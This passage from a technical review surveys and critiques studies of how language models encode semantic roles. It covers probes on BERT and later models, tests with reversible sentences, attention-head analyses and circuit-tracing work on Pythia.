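Every Proto-Agent property scores higher than every Proto-Patient property, with averages of 0.69 and 0.27. This pattern was not visible in the first version of Kuznetsov and Gurevych's paper, which reported the average squared error. By that measure, the probes for "acts by choice" and "created" both had an error of 0.87. Ratings for "created" evidently vary much less than ratings for "acts by choice", so a probe can get close to most of them by guessing the average.

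Change of possession is the property that matters most in the example of John, Mary and the book, but the probe detects it poorly, with a score of 0.26. This is a problem for the idea that a model could build the Recipient role from proto-role properties, though the corpus is small, and a larger one might raise the score.

On the predicate side, none of the property probes clearly relies on particular layers. On the argument side, most of the Proto-Agent probes use the same layers as the probes for roles and grammatical relations. Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared the properties that show this pattern with the findings of Reisinger and colleagues, who built the corpus, and found that most are strongly associated with the subject position. "Stationary" counts as a Proto-Patient property, but it behaves like a Proto-Agent property in this corpus, and its probe follows the Proto-Agent pattern.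 The match isn't exact, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych leave the reasons open.

A probe for "acts by choice" may detect little more than whether a word is the subject, since words for people who act by choice are usually subjects. A probe for sentience could instead rely on the word alone, since "Mary" refers to a sentient being in nearly every sentence. Testing for this would require a baseline that uses BERT's trained word vectors, like the one Tenney and colleagues used.

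### Senses, role sets, verbs and nouns

If the lower layers help with VerbNet and FrameNet roles because they contain the verb's sense, a direct probe for senses should favour those layers too. Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, trained a probe to predict a predicate's PropBank sense, such as buy.01, from the predicate's hidden state alone. A second probe predicted the predicate's role set, which is all the roles that appear with it in the sentence, such as Arg0, Arg1 and Arg2 for "gave" in "John gave Mary a book".

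The table gives the results of linear probes on BERT-base for English verbs. It reports accuracy for senses and F1, which gives partial credit, for role sets.

| Input to the probe | Sense | Role set |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 84.8 | 72.8 |
| Word vectors only | 84.7 | 75.1 |
| Top four layers | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Weighted mix of all layers | 94.4 | 85.7 |

The untrained model scores well on senses because most verbs in the corpus appear in their first sense, so a probe that recognises the verb is usually right. The model also does fairly well on role sets, probably because nearly every verb has an Arg0 or an Arg1.

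The sense probe spread its weight fairly evenly over BERT's layers, with a slight preference for the top ones. The role-set probe relied mostly on layers 6 to 10. The difference was smaller in RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. So information about a verb's sense seems easiest to read from different layers than information about its roles, although PropBank defines roles separately for each sense.

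This conflicts with Kuznetsov and Gurevych's suggestion that the lower layers encode predicate sense. The studies used different versions of BERT, and a PropBank sense is not the same as a frame, so the conflict may be only apparent. A simpler explanation is that the VerbNet and FrameNet probes may have used the lower layers mainly to identify the verb, which is usually enough to guess its sense, and learned in their own training which roles go with it.

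Conia and Navigli then tested whether role sets carry over from verbs to nouns that name events or participants, such as "writer". On nouns, the probe trained on verbs scored 63.3, while a probe trained on nouns scored 77.5, or 68.5 when BERT was untrained. Transfer from nouns to verbs also failed, scoring 67.5 against 72.0 for the untrained control on verbs. If BERT marked a giver the same way for "give" and for a noun such as "gift", transfer should have worked better. However, the controls had an advantage because they could learn how often each role occurs with that kind of predicate. Unlike verbs, nouns can also be their own arguments. For example, "writer" names both an act of writing and its Agent.

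Transfer between languages looks more promising, though the evidence only shows which layers the probes use. In multilingual BERT, the role-set probes put almost no weight on the first five layers and considerable weight on the eighth, in both English and Chinese. This makes it somewhat less likely that language alone caused the odd German result. But Conia and Navigli trained a separate probe for each language, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on English would work on Chinese.

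They also applied their findings to a full role-labelling system. With BERT-large, replacing the top four layers with a mix of all layers raised F1 on verbs from 91.7 to 92.0. Using separate mixes for senses and arguments raised it to 92.5, and also training the system to predict role sets raised it to 92.8. These gains are small, but they show that the difference between senses and arguments has practical consequences beyond probing.

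### Several kinds of role information, or several kinds of label?

Results may differ between schemes because BERT holds several kinds of role information and each scheme picks out a different one. A more modest explanation is that BERT supplies grammar and word identity, and the probe learns to combine them into whatever labels its training data contain.

The high scores are consistent with both explanations. Probes on an untrained copy of BERT do far worse, so the trained model contributes a great deal, but information about grammar and word identity might account for that contribution. The probe could learn from its own training data that "bought" goes with Buyer and Goods, and "sold" with Seller and Goods. BERT wouldn't have to group "buy" with "purchase" or represent a Buyer as a kind of participant.

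The German labels support the modest explanation. The way researchers produced PropBank's numbered labels has no effect on multilingual BERT itself, yet labels derived from frames gave a FrameNet-like result. The failure to transfer from verbs to nouns also counts against a shared representation of roles, though less strongly because the comparison was uneven.

Testing a FrameNet probe on verbs missing from its training data would be more decisive. If it learned Buyer from "buy" and then labelled the subject of "purchase" correctly, BERT's hidden states would have to place the two verbs close together. Researchers could also sort verbs into made-up frames of the same sizes, give each its own role names, and train a second probe on those. A probe that only memorises verbs would do equally well on real and made-up frames. Without such tests, the modest explanation is enough to account for the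 layer differences, and whether BERT itself represents frames remains an open question.

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-scheme comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. Griffiths and Musolesi used only one scheme, QA-SRL. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares several ways of assigning roles to words in language models, but these include a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence and its path through a grammatical tree, which linguists would not call semantic roles. Part of the older pattern seems to hold more widely. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 and found that word identity is easiest to read in early layers and harder to read in deeper ones. The split between predicate and argument may differ in left-to-right models, though, because a verb's hidden state can't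 reflect an object that comes after it.

### Choosing a scheme

Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend that researchers state which scheme and version their data uses, report results for more than one scheme where possible, and check those results in several languages. The German case shows why naming the scheme without its version isn't enough.

The choice of labelling scheme also determines which simpler explanation experimenters must rule out. A probe trained on PropBank labels may be tracking subjects and objects, so its results need to be compared with those for grammatical labels. A FrameNet probe may be recognising individual verbs, so it needs to be tested on verbs that were not in its training data. Both problems also apply to VerbNet probes, but VerbNet's roles are defined the same way for every verb, and its few dozen labels leave more examples of each than FrameNet's hundreds. VerbNet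 is therefore the most practical starting point for a claim about roles such as Recipient, provided that the sentences contain the verbs and core arguments it covers.

Proto-role properties are useful for narrower questions, such as whether a model distinguishes willing participants from unwilling ones. They also suit prompting. *The Curious Case of Control* (2022) asks models about volition and change of state in simple prompts because formal role labels may be missing from their training text. Probes recover volition and sentience well enough to justify further study once researchers have controlled for subject position and the noun itself. The scores for creation, destruction and change of possession are too low to support an explanation.

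## Tests with sentences that swap who did what to whom

In many sentences, the words alone are enough to identify the roles. Given "chef", "onion" and "chopped", people will assume that the chef did the chopping. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, found that people can guess which of two nouns is the subject of a simple English or Russian clause without its word order or context. Probes tested on natural text can also infer roles from the words alone.

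Researchers avoid this with reversible sentences, which are just as plausible when the participants trade places. In "The lawyer saved the author", a reader can't tell who saved whom from general knowledge about lawyers and authors. The reader has to work it out from word order and small words such as "was" and "by".

### Waitresses and customers

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) was an early test of whether BERT's predictions change when two people in a sentence are swapped. It used 88 unfinished sentences from a study of the human brain. One was "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", and its partner swapped the customer and the waitress. "Served" is a natural next word in the first but not in the second. Since both nouns refer to people, a preference for people as agents doesn't help BERT work out who served whom.

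BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the suitable sentence than in the swapped one in 75.0 per cent of cases, and BERT-large did so in 86.4 per cent. Many of the differences were tiny, and when Ettinger counted only those above 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8 and 43.2 per cent. On average, the share of people who chose the verb differed by 0.233 between the two versions.

These weak results don't show that BERT confused the roles. In the restaurant example, "served" was its most likely next word in both versions, but BERT-large gave it a probability 0.6 higher in the version where it fit. The model distinguished the two word orders but didn't find a better verb for what a customer might do to a waitress. Choosing that verb takes knowledge of events as well as roles. Ettinger attributes the errors to weak event knowledge or a poor grasp of what roles imply, not to insensitivity to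 word order.

In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared how GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa respond to three kinds of change to a sentence. They swapped the participants, replaced one of them (an author hires readers instead of an illustrator), or changed the verb's ending ("The hearty meal was devouring"). They then measured how much less probable each change made the verb. Swapping had the smallest effect, and none in the smallest GPT-2. Changing the ending had the largest effect in every model. People's early brain responses, by contrast, are equally insensitive to swaps and to changed endings. Lee and colleagues infer that the models rely on cues from particular words rather than on one general process for roles.

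Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes to judge from the verb's hidden state whether the verb suited its sentence. On swapped sentences, the probes were near chance for the smallest GPT-2, reached about 70 per cent accuracy for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and reached 80 to 90 per cent for RoBERTa-large. They were almost perfect when the verb's ending changed, but that is little evidence about roles, because a probe only had to tell "-ed" from "-ing".

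Finally, Lee and colleagues looked for an attention head that links the verb to its subject. The best head in the smallest GPT-2 put 53 per cent of the verb's attention on the subject and under 20 per cent on the object, whether or not the sentence was plausible. They conclude that models probably assign the roles correctly but make poor use of them when evaluating the verb. The evidence that models assign the roles correctly is thin, because in "which customer the waitress served" the subject is also the noun nearest to the verb, so a head that favours nearby nouns would produce the same numbers.

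### Chefs and onions

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) examines at which layers word order overrides what a word alone suggests about its role. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 examples of each from ordinary text. They then divided the test nouns into typical ones, whose word vector alone indicated the correct role, and atypical ones, whose word vector indicated the wrong role.

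For typical nouns, the probes were accurate from the lowest layer. For atypical nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the word itself, and the probes became accurate only after the middle layers. Typical nouns are so common that the average over all nouns is high at every layer, which hides this change. Any layer-by-layer result from natural text, including those for semantic roles, could have the same problem.

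Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped subjects and objects automatically to produce sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes classified the same noun as an object in the original sentence and a subject in the swapped one. When they shuffled each sentence so that no word moved more than two places, the probes did little better than chance on atypical nouns, so a noun's rough position was not enough to tell subjects from objects.

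Lee and colleagues object that these results may depend on properties of the nouns, such as whether they refer to living things. This objection is weak for the swapped pairs, because an onion is lifeless in both sentences and the probe still changes its label. A more serious limitation is that subject and object are grammatical roles, not semantic ones. In active sentences with verbs like "chop", the subject is also the Agent, so a test for Agents needs passives as well.

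### Two invented nouns

Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022), in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, used active and passive sentences to test whether BERT connects the different positions a Recipient can take or learns each construction separately. English can express the same transfer in several ways, including "I gave the dog the ball", "I gave the ball to the dog", "The dog was given the ball" and "The ball was given to the dog". In all four, the dog is the Recipient and the ball is the Theme.

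They turned two unused entries in BERT's vocabulary into nouns, "thax" for Themes and "ricket" for Recipients. They trained only the vectors for these two words, on four sentences such as "I gave the ricket a box". Then they hid the nouns in new sentences and checked which of the two words BERT gave a higher probability in each position.

After training on active sentences like "gave the dog the ball", BERT chose correctly every time, in both constructions and in both active and passive. This was true even of "A … was given the …", where the subject is a Recipient, as in "Mary was given a book". After training on sentences like "gave the ball to the dog", it chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

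Transfer to other verbs was uneven. Petty and colleagues trained RoBERTa on "give" and tested it with "teach", "send" and "tell". It placed "ricket" correctly at least 91 per cent of the time with all three verbs. It placed "thax" correctly 90 to 100 per cent of the time with "teach", but only 15 to 45 per cent with "tell" in sentences of the "to" type, where it usually preferred "ricket" in both positions.

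Petty and colleagues suggest that training may have moved "ricket" close to words for people, so it fits any position that usually holds a person. Their first experiment supports this, since in all four constructions BERT predicted mostly living things for the Recipient and mostly objects for the Theme. The transfer from active to passive therefore shows that BERT has learned what kind of noun to expect in each position, but not that it has a category of Recipients. A stricter test would use a verb that takes people in both positions, such as "introduce" in "The teacher introduced the thax to the ricket".

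### Sentence similarity in four models

The most thorough study of reversible sentences is *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* by Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025). They tested BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all trained only to predict words. In their first experiment, they changed each of 94 active sentences in four ways. The table shows the changes to "The lawyer saved the author" and ranks each version by its similarity to the original, from 1 (most similar) to 4 (least similar).

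| New sentence | Event | Syntax | Rank in all four models | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | same | 1 | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive | 2 | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | 3 | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | swapped | passive | 4 | low |

For the models, Denning and colleagues took one hidden state per sentence, from the full stop or, in BERT, from a special token at the start. They measured the similarity of two sentences as the cosine of the angle between their hidden states. The ranks come from the last layer, but the main result held across layers. For the human ratings, 117 people judged the similarity of sentence pairs on a scale from 1 to 100, with unrelated pairs mixed in to disguise the study's purpose.

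People judged similarity by the event described. They rated the passive version as more similar to the original than the version with swapped roles, and the swapped version no higher than the sentence in the last row, which changes everything. In the models, the swapped version was closer to the original than the passive version was. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' hidden states more than semantic roles do.

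Word overlap may account for part of this result. "The author saved the lawyer" contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The third row also suggests that wording has the largest effect, since a sentence with the same event and syntax ranked below both versions that kept the original nouns and verb. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes the same problem for models that turn whole texts into vectors. "The snake bites the tiger" shares more words with "The tiger bites the snake" than with its correct paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent".

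The comparison with people is also uneven. Participants rating how similar two sentences are naturally consider what the sentences mean, but cosine similarity gives equal weight to everything in the hidden state. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they measured internal states in models and answers to a question in people.

### What a cosine can hide

Even with wording under control, a low similarity score would not show that a model lacks role information. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of three parts at right angles to one another:

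$$h = c + \sigma s + \rho u$$

Here *c* stands for the words, *s* for the syntax and *u* for the roles. The sign *σ* is +1 for active and −1 for passive, and *ρ* is +1 if the lawyer saves the author and −1 if the author saves the lawyer. The similarities to the original sentence are then

$$\cos_{\text{swapped}} = \frac{|c|^2 + |s|^2 - |u|^2}{|c|^2 + |s|^2 + |u|^2}, \qquad \cos_{\text{passive}} = \frac{|c|^2 - |s|^2 + |u|^2}{|c|^2 + |s|^2 + |u|^2}$$

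The swapped sentence is closer to the original than the passive is whenever *s* is longer than *u*. If the squared lengths are 90 for words, 9 for syntax and 1 for roles, the swapped sentence scores 0.98 and the passive 0.82. Yet a probe that used only the component along *u* would get every role right. In this simple picture, the experiment shows that the role part is smaller than the syntax part, but not whether it is zero.

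Neural networks give very different amounts of space to different features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that a feature's share depends partly on how complex it is and when the network learned it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that these differences can strongly bias the conclusions drawn from similarity comparisons and other common analyses.

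### Same roles or swapped roles?

Denning and colleagues designed their second experiment to find role information that overall similarity might miss. They wrote 50 sets of sentences about one person giving something to another. Each set uses 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". Every construction appears once with the man as giver and once with the woman, which makes 1,200 sentences. No simple rule based on word order or the word "by" identifies the giver in all 12 constructions.

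Cosine similarity again showed little sensitivity to roles. When two sentences had one syntactic difference, such as active versus passive voice, similarity in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon was slightly higher for pairs with matching roles. This advantage disappeared or reversed with two or three differences, and BERT never showed it. People rated pairs with matching roles as more similar in all these cases.

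In the main test, Denning and colleagues subtracted one hidden state from the other for each pair of sentences and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the roles matched. They trained it on ten of the twelve constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of constructions. Accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged between 59 and 67 per cent, but its results for individual pairs of constructions ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent.

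This design could fail even if a model recorded roles perfectly. Suppose again that the hidden state contains +*u* when the man is the giver and −*u* when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's hidden state from the other's cancels this component if the roles match, and leaves +2*u* or −2*u* if they are swapped, depending on which sentence comes first. The matching pairs then lie between the two groups of swapped pairs, so no single threshold separates matching from swapped. A linear probe could easily identify the giver in each sentence, but it could not detect from the difference whether the roles match.

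The order of subtraction therefore matters, and Denning and colleagues don't report it. Suppose they always subtracted construction B from construction A. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the scores that a linear classifier gives the two sentences with the man as giver, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the scores for the two with the woman. Then

$$\underbrace{(a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2)}_{\text{matching}} = \underbrace{(a_1 - b_2) + (a_2 - b_1)}_{\text{swapped}}$$

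The scores of the two matching pairs have the same sum as those of the two swapped pairs, so no threshold can put both matching pairs on one side and both swapped pairs on the other. The classifier could get at most three of the four pairs right, whatever the hidden states contained. A random order would have the same ceiling of 75 per cent on average.

But one pair of constructions reached 99.5 per cent, so the order of subtraction must have depended on who the giver was. For example, if the sentence with the man as giver always came first, every swapped pair would give +2*u*, which a linear classifier could separate from zero. So the order of subtraction is unlikely to explain the low scores.

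A second problem with the design is that a single linear classifier had to serve all 50 sets of sentences. It would perform poorly if the final hidden state records the giver differently for different nouns, for example if one direction marks the man as giver and another marks a chef as giver. Denning and colleagues chose linear classifiers because researchers have found many other concepts represented linearly, but they accept that roles might be represented nonlinearly.

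### BERT's attention heads

Denning and colleagues found much clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads. For each of the 144 heads, they took ten attention weights per sentence, covering the giver, the receiver, the verb and the object. They joined the weights for two sentences and trained the same kind of classifier to predict whether the roles matched. They tested only BERT, because the method needs attention in both directions.

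Several heads did well, and the best, head 5 in layer 11, averaged 79 per cent accuracy on constructions that were not in its training data. Its accuracy stayed between 78 and 80 per cent whether the pairs differed in none, one, two or three syntactic respects. In this head, the verb and the object put more weight on the giver than on the receiver, and the receiver put more weight on the giver than the giver did on the receiver. The pattern held in most of the 12 constructions, regardless of which noun was the subject. This makes the head a better candidate for tracking Agents than those Lee and colleagues examined using sentences in which the Agent was always the subject.

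Denning and colleagues compare the 79 per cent with a human figure of 70.3 per cent, but the human figure is the share of participants who rated matching pairs as more similar than swapped ones. The participants did not have to say who gave the milk, and they would presumably have made few mistakes if asked.

The contrast between attention heads and hidden units is less sharp than it looks. The researchers had located the relevant words beforehand, so each input to the attention classifier was the weight from one known word to another. The classifier for hidden units received a single vector for the whole sentence and had to learn which part of it concerned which noun.

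An attention head gets its information only from the hidden states. If its query at "gave" matches the key at "man" when the man is the giver, and the key at "woman" when she is, the hidden states for those two nouns must already differ according to role. BERT's hidden states at the nouns therefore contain role information, whether or not the token that stands for the whole sentence also contains it. Probes that read the predicate and argument directly, like those of Tenney and colleagues, are thus applied to hidden states where role information is present.

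To learn whether BERT needs head 5 in layer 11 to handle givers, an experimenter would have to disable it.

### Larger models

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) examines each sentence separately, which avoids the difficulties with sentence pairs. It tests Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 2,400 test sentences use three pairs of nouns: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. Each noun appears as agent and as patient, and in first and second position, in several constructions.

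A linear probe on the final token correctly classified whether a given noun was the agent in 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of sentences. This is strong evidence that the models combine word order with grammatical voice. A noun in first position is the agent of an active sentence but the patient of a passive one, so neither position nor voice alone predicts the role. If the hidden state encoded position and voice only separately, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

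It's unclear why these scores are so much higher than those for GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models are larger and newer, but the question is also easier, and these probes were not given the strict test on new constructions that Denning and colleagues used. Someone would have to run both designs on the same models to find out.

The models were sometimes less accurate than the probes. When Dawlah and colleagues followed each sentence with a question such as "Who treated someone?", Qwen3.6-27B favoured the right noun 79.0 per cent of the time, although a probe could read the role from its hidden states in 98.9 per cent of sentences. The smaller Gemma scored 88.3 per cent and the larger one, which Google had also trained to follow instructions, scored 99.0 per cent.

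The probes also failed to carry over to new nouns. Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two noun pairs and tested them on a third. At the final token, accuracy fell to 28.3 per cent, well below chance, which they attribute to the probing set-up. At the noun's own token, it was 59.4 to 64.4 per cent, which they take as evidence of a general direction for roles. In Qwen3.6-27B, however, a probe limited to 16 random directions transferred better than one that used the whole hidden state (71.3 against 59.4 per cent), so the full probe had probably learned too much about the training nouns. Training on dozens of pairs might give a better result. So far, it is much easier to read from these models which noun is the agent when the probe was trained on those nouns than to find a general Agent category that also covers new ones.

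## Disabling and tracing the parts that handle roles

An attention head that attends to the giver across a dozen constructions is a good candidate for handling Agents, but the model may not use the information it picks up. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, one of the first studies to look for frames inside BERT. They took 473 short FrameNet sentences in which the frame-evoking word was at least two tokens away from a core frame element, and recorded the highest attention weight between the two for each of BERT-base's 144 heads. Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both put a high weight on "he" when processing "agitated".

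Kovaleva and colleagues rightly call this evidence limited. They point out that both heads are above the 99th percentile, but the top two of any 144 heads would be. "He" is also the grammatical subject, so the heads may follow grammar rather than frames. More importantly, the two heads were not essential when BERT was fine-tuned for benchmark tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling some heads even raised scores, by up to 3.2 points. This doesn't prove that the two heads do nothing, since other heads may carry the same information and the benchmarks may not require it. But a match between a head's attention and FrameNet is weak evidence that the model relies on that head.

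### Three ways to interfere with a model

Suppose a left-to-right model predicts "office" after "The courier delivered the package to the" and "truck" after "The courier delivered the package with the". The prompts differ in one word, and the next noun is a Goal in the first and an Instrument in the second. Researchers can use ablation, activation patching or edge attribution to look for the parts of the model that produce this difference.

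Ablation disables a part, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If "office" then becomes less likely after "to the", the model was using that head. The average is usually safer, because later layers rarely receive all zeros from a head in normal use and may fail for reasons unrelated to roles. But ablation can't show whether the head deals with Goals in particular or is needed for every sentence.

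Activation patching is more specific. The experimenter runs the model on the "with" prompt, saves the head's output, and inserts it while the model processes the "to" prompt. If "truck" is now the more probable continuation, the head's output carries enough of the difference between the prompts to change the continuation. Patching a head whose output is the same for both prompts has no effect, however important the head is otherwise.

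Patching also works on a single connection, or edge, between two parts. Pythia 1B, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and a feed-forward block (all the layer's neurons together). That makes 144 parts with about 27,000 connections, if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate destinations. Patching every connection for thousands of prompts would take too long, so edge attribution estimates the results instead. For a connection from part *u* to part *v*, the score is

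$$S_{u \to v} = \left(z_u^{\text{with}} - z_u^{\text{to}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v^{(k)}$$

The first factor is the difference between *u*'s outputs on the two prompts. The second is an average gradient, which measures how fast the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of "office", changes as the input to *v* changes. If *u*'s output had only two numbers, which changed by 0.2 and −0.1, and the average gradient were (3, 1), the score would be (0.2 × 3) + (−0.1 × 1) = 0.5. Patching this connection should then raise the loss by about 0.5, which would cut the probability of "office" by about 39 per cent.

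A single gradient can mislead because it measures the effect of a small change, which can be near zero even when a larger change would alter the output. The "integrated gradients" part of the method therefore averages the gradients at *m* points on a straight line between the two prompts' input vectors. The result is still an estimate, so researchers need to confirm the important connections with real interventions.

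### Circuits for eight roles

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, applied this method to prompts like the courier pair, with *m* = 5. They used their procedure, COMPASS, to study eight roles in three Pythia models, with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.2 1B. EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models throughout training, so the researchers could follow each circuit from the start of training to the final step, 143,000.

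A program generated the prompts by filling a template with an agent, a verb, an object and a phrase such as "to the" or "about the". Both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model's top prediction was right for both prompts, which left about 6,000 to 8,000 pairs per model. The sentences don't have to make sense. For example, the right answer for "The driver sent the wall to the" is "office".

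At each checkpoint, Aljaafari and colleagues kept the 200 connections with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and treated these as the role's circuit. A part's importance is the sum of the scores of its connections within the circuit. They also ran each circuit by itself and calculated its faithfulness:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(E) - M(\varnothing)}$$

*M(C)* is the model's accuracy with only the circuit's connections active, *M(E)* its accuracy with all connections, and *M(∅)* its accuracy with none. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone is as accurate as the whole model.

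The table shows results for Pythia 1B. The second column gives the share of importance held by the 20 most important parts at the end of training. The third comes from simplified diagrams of the final circuits. The last two give the training step from which the researchers consider the circuit necessary and the step from which its list of top parts stays roughly the same.

| Role | Top 20 parts (%) | Parts in diagram (heads) | Necessary from | Stable from |
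|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 90.6 | 22 (6) | never | 50,000 |
| Goal | 93.1 | 18 (3) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Instrument | 91.7 | 20 (4) | 32 | 128 |
| Location | 89.7 | 20 (4) | 128 | 128 |
| Path | 88.9 | 18 (2) | 64 | 1,000 |
| Source | 91.7 | 19 (5) | 512 | 5,000 |
| Time | 91.0 | 22 (7) | 512 | 5,000 |
| Topic | 90.8 | 19 (4) | 512 | 5,000 |

Aljaafari and colleagues emphasise the roles Beneficiary, Instrument, Location and Time, for which the top 20 parts hold 89 to 92 per cent. They also report little overlap between the circuits for different roles, and conclude that language models handle roles with compact, largely separate circuits that form gradually during training.

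### How compact are the circuits?

The figure of about 90 per cent covers only the 200 selected connections. These connections touch 31 to 36 parts, so any 20 parts would hold 56 to 65 per cent even if all the parts were equally important. Aljaafari and colleagues don't say what share of the whole model's attribution lies in the 200 connections. The concentration they report therefore can't show that a small part of the model handles roles.

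The parts are also large. Each diagram contains 14 to 16 parts that are not heads. By the paper's definitions, these can only be feed-forward blocks or the model's input and output, so every circuit includes at least 12 of the 16 feed-forward blocks. Each block has 8,192 neurons, so a circuit with about 20 parts includes at least three quarters of the model's neurons.

The same counts are hard to reconcile with separate circuits for each role. The Instrument and Location diagrams each include 16 of the 18 possible parts that are not heads, so they must share at least 14. They also share two heads, which makes at least 16 shared parts out of at most 24, or at least two thirds. Of these two heads, head 2 in layer 12 appears in the diagrams for all eight roles, and head 5 in layer 14 appears in seven. They look more like general machinery for predicting a noun than parts of a circuit for one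 role. Roles could still differ in how the shared parts connect, but that is a weaker claim than separate circuits.

### Roles or prepositions?

The prompts in each pair differ only in their preposition, so edge attribution picks out whatever responds to that difference. That could be a mechanism for Instruments, or one for predicting nouns that often follow "with the". The nonsense prompts favour the second explanation, because a model that continues "The driver sent the wall to the" with "office" is probably relying more on "to the" than on any event the sentence describes.

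A test needs sentences in which the same preposition marks different roles, or the same role appears with and without a preposition. Aljaafari and colleagues mention both kinds in their appendix but don't test their circuits on them. "With the truck" names an Instrument, while "with Mary" names a companion. Mary has the same role in "give the book to Mary" and "give Mary the book". Their eight roles also leave out Agent and Theme, which usually appear without a preposition and are the roles most relevant to who did what to whom.

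They checked whether two of the circuits still work when the prompts are reworded. For Location they swapped "in the", "at the" and "near the" for one another, and for Instrument they swapped "with the", "using the" and "by the". They kept only the new prompts for which the model still gave the original answer. Faithfulness rose from about 0.64 to 0.66 for Instrument and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for Location, and the share held by the top 20 parts barely changed.

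This is the best evidence in the paper that the circuits respond to more than one preposition. But it covers only two roles, and the new phrases often lead to the same kinds of noun as the old ones. A similar degree of concentration also doesn't mean that the same parts are involved. Aljaafari and colleagues announce a comparison of the parts but never report its result. Running the Instrument circuit on Location prompts would be an informative control. If it did nearly as well as the Location circuit, we could learn little about either role from the faithfulness scores.

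The paper also argues that a circuit's structure does not simply reflect how often its prepositions appear in training text. It reports no statistically significant correlation between frequency and features of the circuits, but with only eight roles, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. The largest was 0.43, so a moderate effect of frequency remains possible.

### When do the circuits start to matter?

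According to the table, the Goal circuit is necessary at step 0, when the model still has random weights. No circuit can be necessary for a skill the model doesn't have yet, so something is wrong with the measure.

The paper defines necessity in more than one way. One definition reasonably requires that disabling the circuit reliably harms performance. Another requires only that the circuit running alone does worse than the full model, so a circuit that did nothing would pass. The Beneficiary circuit is never classed as necessary because it fails a third test, a threshold for faithfulness, which measures whether a circuit is sufficient. But a sufficient circuit may be unnecessary if the model has another way to reach the same answer. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the Beneficiary circuit as useful but not provably necessary, so their strongest causal claim fails for one of the four roles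 they emphasise.

The training steps at which circuits stabilize don't match the paper's description either. The caption of the table with the four main roles says that all of them stabilize within about 2,000 steps, but the table gives 5,000 for Time and 50,000 for Beneficiary. The text also describes circuits as stabilizing long before they become necessary. That is true of Goal, Location and Time in Pythia 14M, but in Pythia 1B no circuit stabilizes before it becomes necessary, and only Location does both at the same step.

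A study of grammar in the same model makes the early dates even less plausible. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how Pythia 1B learns to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Through step 512, the model preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject and got under 2 per cent of the pairs right. By step 2,000 it got 99 per cent right. At step 32, a model that can't yet match verbs to plural subjects is very unlikely to depend on a circuit for Instruments, though it may well have learned that some nouns are common after "with the".

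Yao and colleagues also left the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of attention heads, because their scores involve dividing by the model's preference for the right verb, which is close to zero at that stage. Faithfulness has the same weakness when the full model is hardly more accurate than the model with no connections, because small fluctuations in accuracy can then produce large changes in the score.

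The claim of gradual formation has more support, since the size and density of the circuits mostly change smoothly. But Aljaafari and colleagues go too far when they say that wide confidence intervals rule out a sudden transition. Wide intervals mean that the data don't show when a transition happened, if there was one. For Instrument, the estimated turning point of 50,000 steps is outside its own confidence interval of 128 to 10,000 steps.

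### Do different models share a circuit?

Aljaafari and colleagues also compared circuits between models. In this table, overlap is the number of items that appear on both top-30 lists, as a percentage of all the distinct items on the two lists.

| Models | Shared parts | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M and 410M | 24 | 11 |
| Pythia 14M and 1B | 29 | 12 |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 42 | 17 |
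| Pythia 1B and Llama 1B | 51 | 14 |

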